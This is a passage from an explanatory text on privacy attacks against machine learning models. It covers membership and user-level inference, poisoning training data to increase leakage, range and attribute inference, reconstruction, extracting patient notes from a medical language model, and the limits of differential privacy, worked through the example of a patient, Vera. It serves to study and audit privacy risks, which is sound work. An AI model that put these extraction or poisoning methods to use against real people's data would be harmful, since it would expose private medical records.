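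Deletions can also expose the people whose records remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by making deletion requests. This works even if the model owner retrains perfectly without the deleted records each time, and even though the same tasks are safe when nobody can delete anything.

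### Supplying some of the training data

An attacker may have contributed to the training set as another patient, a partner hospital or the author of a web page. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that such an attacker can poison the data to make a model leak more about other people's records. The paper tested this with membership inference, attribute inference and the extraction of text from language models. In its game, the attacker supplies some records before training, the challenger trains on these together with the ordinary data, and the attacker can then only query the model.

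Record B in the earlier example was nearly undetectable, with a TPR of 1.7% at a 1% FPR. If records planted in the training data widened the gap between its "in" and "out" logits from 0.2 standard deviations to 2, the same as record A's, its TPR would rise to 37% without any change to record B itself. An audit on clean training data would still report 1.7%.

Differential privacy covers poisoning without any modification, because its guarantee holds whatever the other records are.

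### One person, many records

A differential privacy guarantee hides the presence of one unit, which by default is a single record. A patient's guarantee therefore weakens with every extra record they have, as it did for the woman with 18 mammograms. With ε = 1 per record, the limit on the adversary's advantage is 0.46 for a patient with one record, 0.91 with three and 0.99 with five.

Attackers also benefit from having more records. Puerto and colleagues combined the scores of many paragraphs to test whole documents and collections of documents. Membership inference then succeeded on both pretrained and fine-tuned language models, where most tests of single texts had failed.

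Salem and colleagues describe two games in which the target is a person. In the user-level game, each person's records come from their own distribution, and the adversary has the exact set of one person's records, which either all go into training or all stay out. In the subject-level game, the adversary knows only what the person's records tend to look like. An insurer with copies of all the letters about Vera that the hospital may have used plays the user-level game, while an insurer with other letters about her plays something closer to the subject-level game. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) draws a similar distinction, and uses "user inference" to mean finding out whether a model was trained on any of a person's data. According to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), most research still assumes that the attacker has at least one sample connected with the target.

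A guarantee for each patient can also be too weak if one patient's presence makes another's more likely. Suppose a study recruited whole families, so either Vera, her mother and her two sisters all took part or none of them did. The two cases the insurer wants to tell apart then differ by four people, and an ε of 1 for each person guarantees only an ε of 4 between those cases.

Humphries and colleagues show that with dependent records the effective ε can grow with the size of the training set. When they used a clustering algorithm to split real datasets into members and non-members, ordinary black-box attacks could identify members perfectly despite differentially private training. They stress that this is consistent with differential privacy. The guarantee limits what Vera's own record adds to the model, and here the information comes from other people's records.

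### Records that almost match

An insurer that has Vera's blood test from a month after the hospital's holds a non-member by definition, even if the hospital trained on her. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that finding a close match should count as a privacy leak. They replace the target record with a range of records:

1. The challenger trains a model and flips a fair coin.
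2. On heads, they pick a range that contains at least one training record. On tails, they pick one that contains none.
3. The adversary receives the range and the model, can draw samples from the range, and guesses how the coin landed.

The range could be every blood test within normal monthly variation of Vera's values, or every record that matches hers on the fields the attacker knows. If the range is all the data from one owner, the attack becomes user-level inference.

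Exact-match attacks can miss altered copies of training data. In one example, mirroring a photograph of a dog reduced its membership score from very high to nearly zero because the model had never trained on mirrored pictures. Mirroring all the test pictures could lower the attack's AUC by 20%. On picture datasets, a simple range attack that drew as few as 15 samples did at least 5% better than ordinary membership inference.

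Combining the samples' scores is difficult. Taking the highest score makes sense if the actual training record is among the samples, which is very unlikely. A weighted average requires knowing how probable each record in the range is. And if the range is wide enough to include other patients, a correct "yes" shows only that the hospital trained on somebody like Vera.

### Learning something other than membership

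Auditors often use membership inference as a proxy for worse leaks. Salem and colleagues worked out when it can serve as one.

In attribute inference, an attacker who has all of Vera's record except her HIV status uses the model to guess it. Salem and colleagues measure the attack's advantage as its success rate on members minus its success rate on people from the general population. Anyone with a complete record can turn such an attack into membership inference by hiding the HIV status, running the attack, and answering "member" if the guess is right. If the guess is right for 70% of members and 60% of other people, both attacks have an advantage of 0.1. So if no membership attacker can get an advantage above 0.1 against a model, no attribute attacker can either.

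The converse is weaker, because a limit on attribute inference implies a limit on membership inference that is larger by a factor of the number of possible attribute values. For a postcode with 1,000 possible values, the resulting limit is usually too loose to be useful.

The attacker in this example still guesses correctly for 60% of people whose records were not in the training data, because it has learned how HIV status relates to the rest of the record. Membership inference doesn't measure the success of such guesses, and Salem and colleagues say it is debatable whether they count as a privacy risk.

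Reconstruction can succeed even when membership inference barely beats guessing. Suppose the hospital asks 10,000 patients a yes-or-no question to which half the population would answer yes, and publishes only the number of yeses. Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage in the standard membership game is then at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients, or 0.01 here. But a former employee who knows the other 9,999 answers can subtract them from the total and get Vera's. The total also reveals fairly precisely what share of the population would say yes, which is property inference. Adding enough noise for differential privacy would prevent the employee from being sure of Vera's answer, but would barely affect the estimate of the share.

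Resisting strong membership inference, where the adversary also knows all the other records, does limit reconstruction. If an attacker can, with probability $\gamma$, reconstruct the last record to within less than half the distance between the two candidates, their advantage in the strong game is at least $2\gamma - 1$. At ε = 1, $\gamma$ is therefore at most 73%.

| Harm | Does resisting the standard membership game limit it? | Does differential privacy limit it? |
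|---|---|---|
| Guessing a member's hidden attribute better than a non-member's | Yes, to the same advantage | Yes |
| Reconstructing a record when the attacker knows all the others | No | Yes |
| Learning a property of the whole group | No | No |

All the attackers in the table except the last start with much of the data, but a language model may reveal a patient's record to someone who has none of it. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 family-medicine patients, then prompted it with what different people might know about a patient.

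Prompting the model with public facts such as age, marital status and occupation revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, 96% of the model's outputs contained passages copied from the patient's notes. An appointment reminder could supply most of these details. The outputs also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who hadn't (AUC 0.91) and patients with HIV from those without it (AUC 0.82). To separate leaks from educated guesses, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it.

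Conditions favoured the attacker, because the notes still identified the patients and everyone in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The amount of verbatim copying also overstates the harm, since 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording. Even so, an audit that gave the attacker the note and tested only for membership would have missed this danger.

### A harm that needs no attacker

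Memorisation can harm Vera even if nobody tries to find out anything about her. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied how a model assesses new records of patients whose old records it trained on. As in their privacy audit, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, but this time only on earlier records. For each patient, they compared the predictions on later records from models that had trained on that patient with those from models that hadn't.

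They found significant differences in all four datasets they studied. In the emergency department data, random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later records, compared with only 0.04% for logistic regression. The differences were usually small, but across the datasets some exceeded 70 percentage points. Some electrocardiograms were still affected more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. When the researchers divided the models at random instead, they found no significant differences.

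When a model has trained on a patient's data, its predictions for that patient shift towards their earlier state of health. If Vera had a normal electrocardiogram in the training data and later has a heart attack, the model may be less likely to detect it. Models trained on a patient were significantly worse at detecting new conditions, but more accurate when the patient's health hadn't changed. Most patients return with their health unchanged, so a hospital that tests its model on returning patients could overestimate its accuracy.

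The number of additional missed diagnoses was modest, and the study simulated deployment without doctors checking the results. The researchers had also deliberately included more new conditions than usual. Anonymising the records still doesn't prevent this harm, and it makes the patients at risk harder to identify.

Differential privacy helped, but how much depended heavily on whether it protected individual records or whole patients. With record-level protection at ε = 1, a substantial share of the later records still changed significantly. With patient-level protection, at most two later records in either of the two electrocardiogram datasets changed significantly, even at ε = 1,000. Knolle and colleagues achieved this by keeping only one training record per patient, which also reduced accuracy. They warn that duplicate patient entries and similarities between relatives can weaken even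 patient-level protection.

### What a failed attack rules out

On the smaller shopping dataset, Suri and colleagues compared their attack with LiRA on 500 members at an FPR of about 5%. LiRA found 22% of the members and their attack found 23%, but the two disagreed on 28%. The attacks therefore had only about 8% of members in common and together found about 37%. If LiRA fails to detect Vera, another attack of similar overall strength may still succeed. A failed attack is evidence only about that attack, with the access, reference data and amount of computing it used. Failures are more reassuring when the attacks are more varied and better informed, but they can't establish a limit on all attacks.

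A differential privacy proof limits all attacks, within its unit and assumptions. If the hospital can prove ε = 1 per patient for everything it ever releases, an attacker can't exceed that limit by using published parameters, planting records or comparing versions of the model. Separate proofs for each release are weaker, since ten releases that each use Vera's data at ε = 1 can add up to as much as ε = 10. Neither kind of proof covers what her sisters' records reveal about her, or what the model reveals about everyone in her region. Both also assume that the code is correct, which a successful attack can disprove but a failed one can't confirm.
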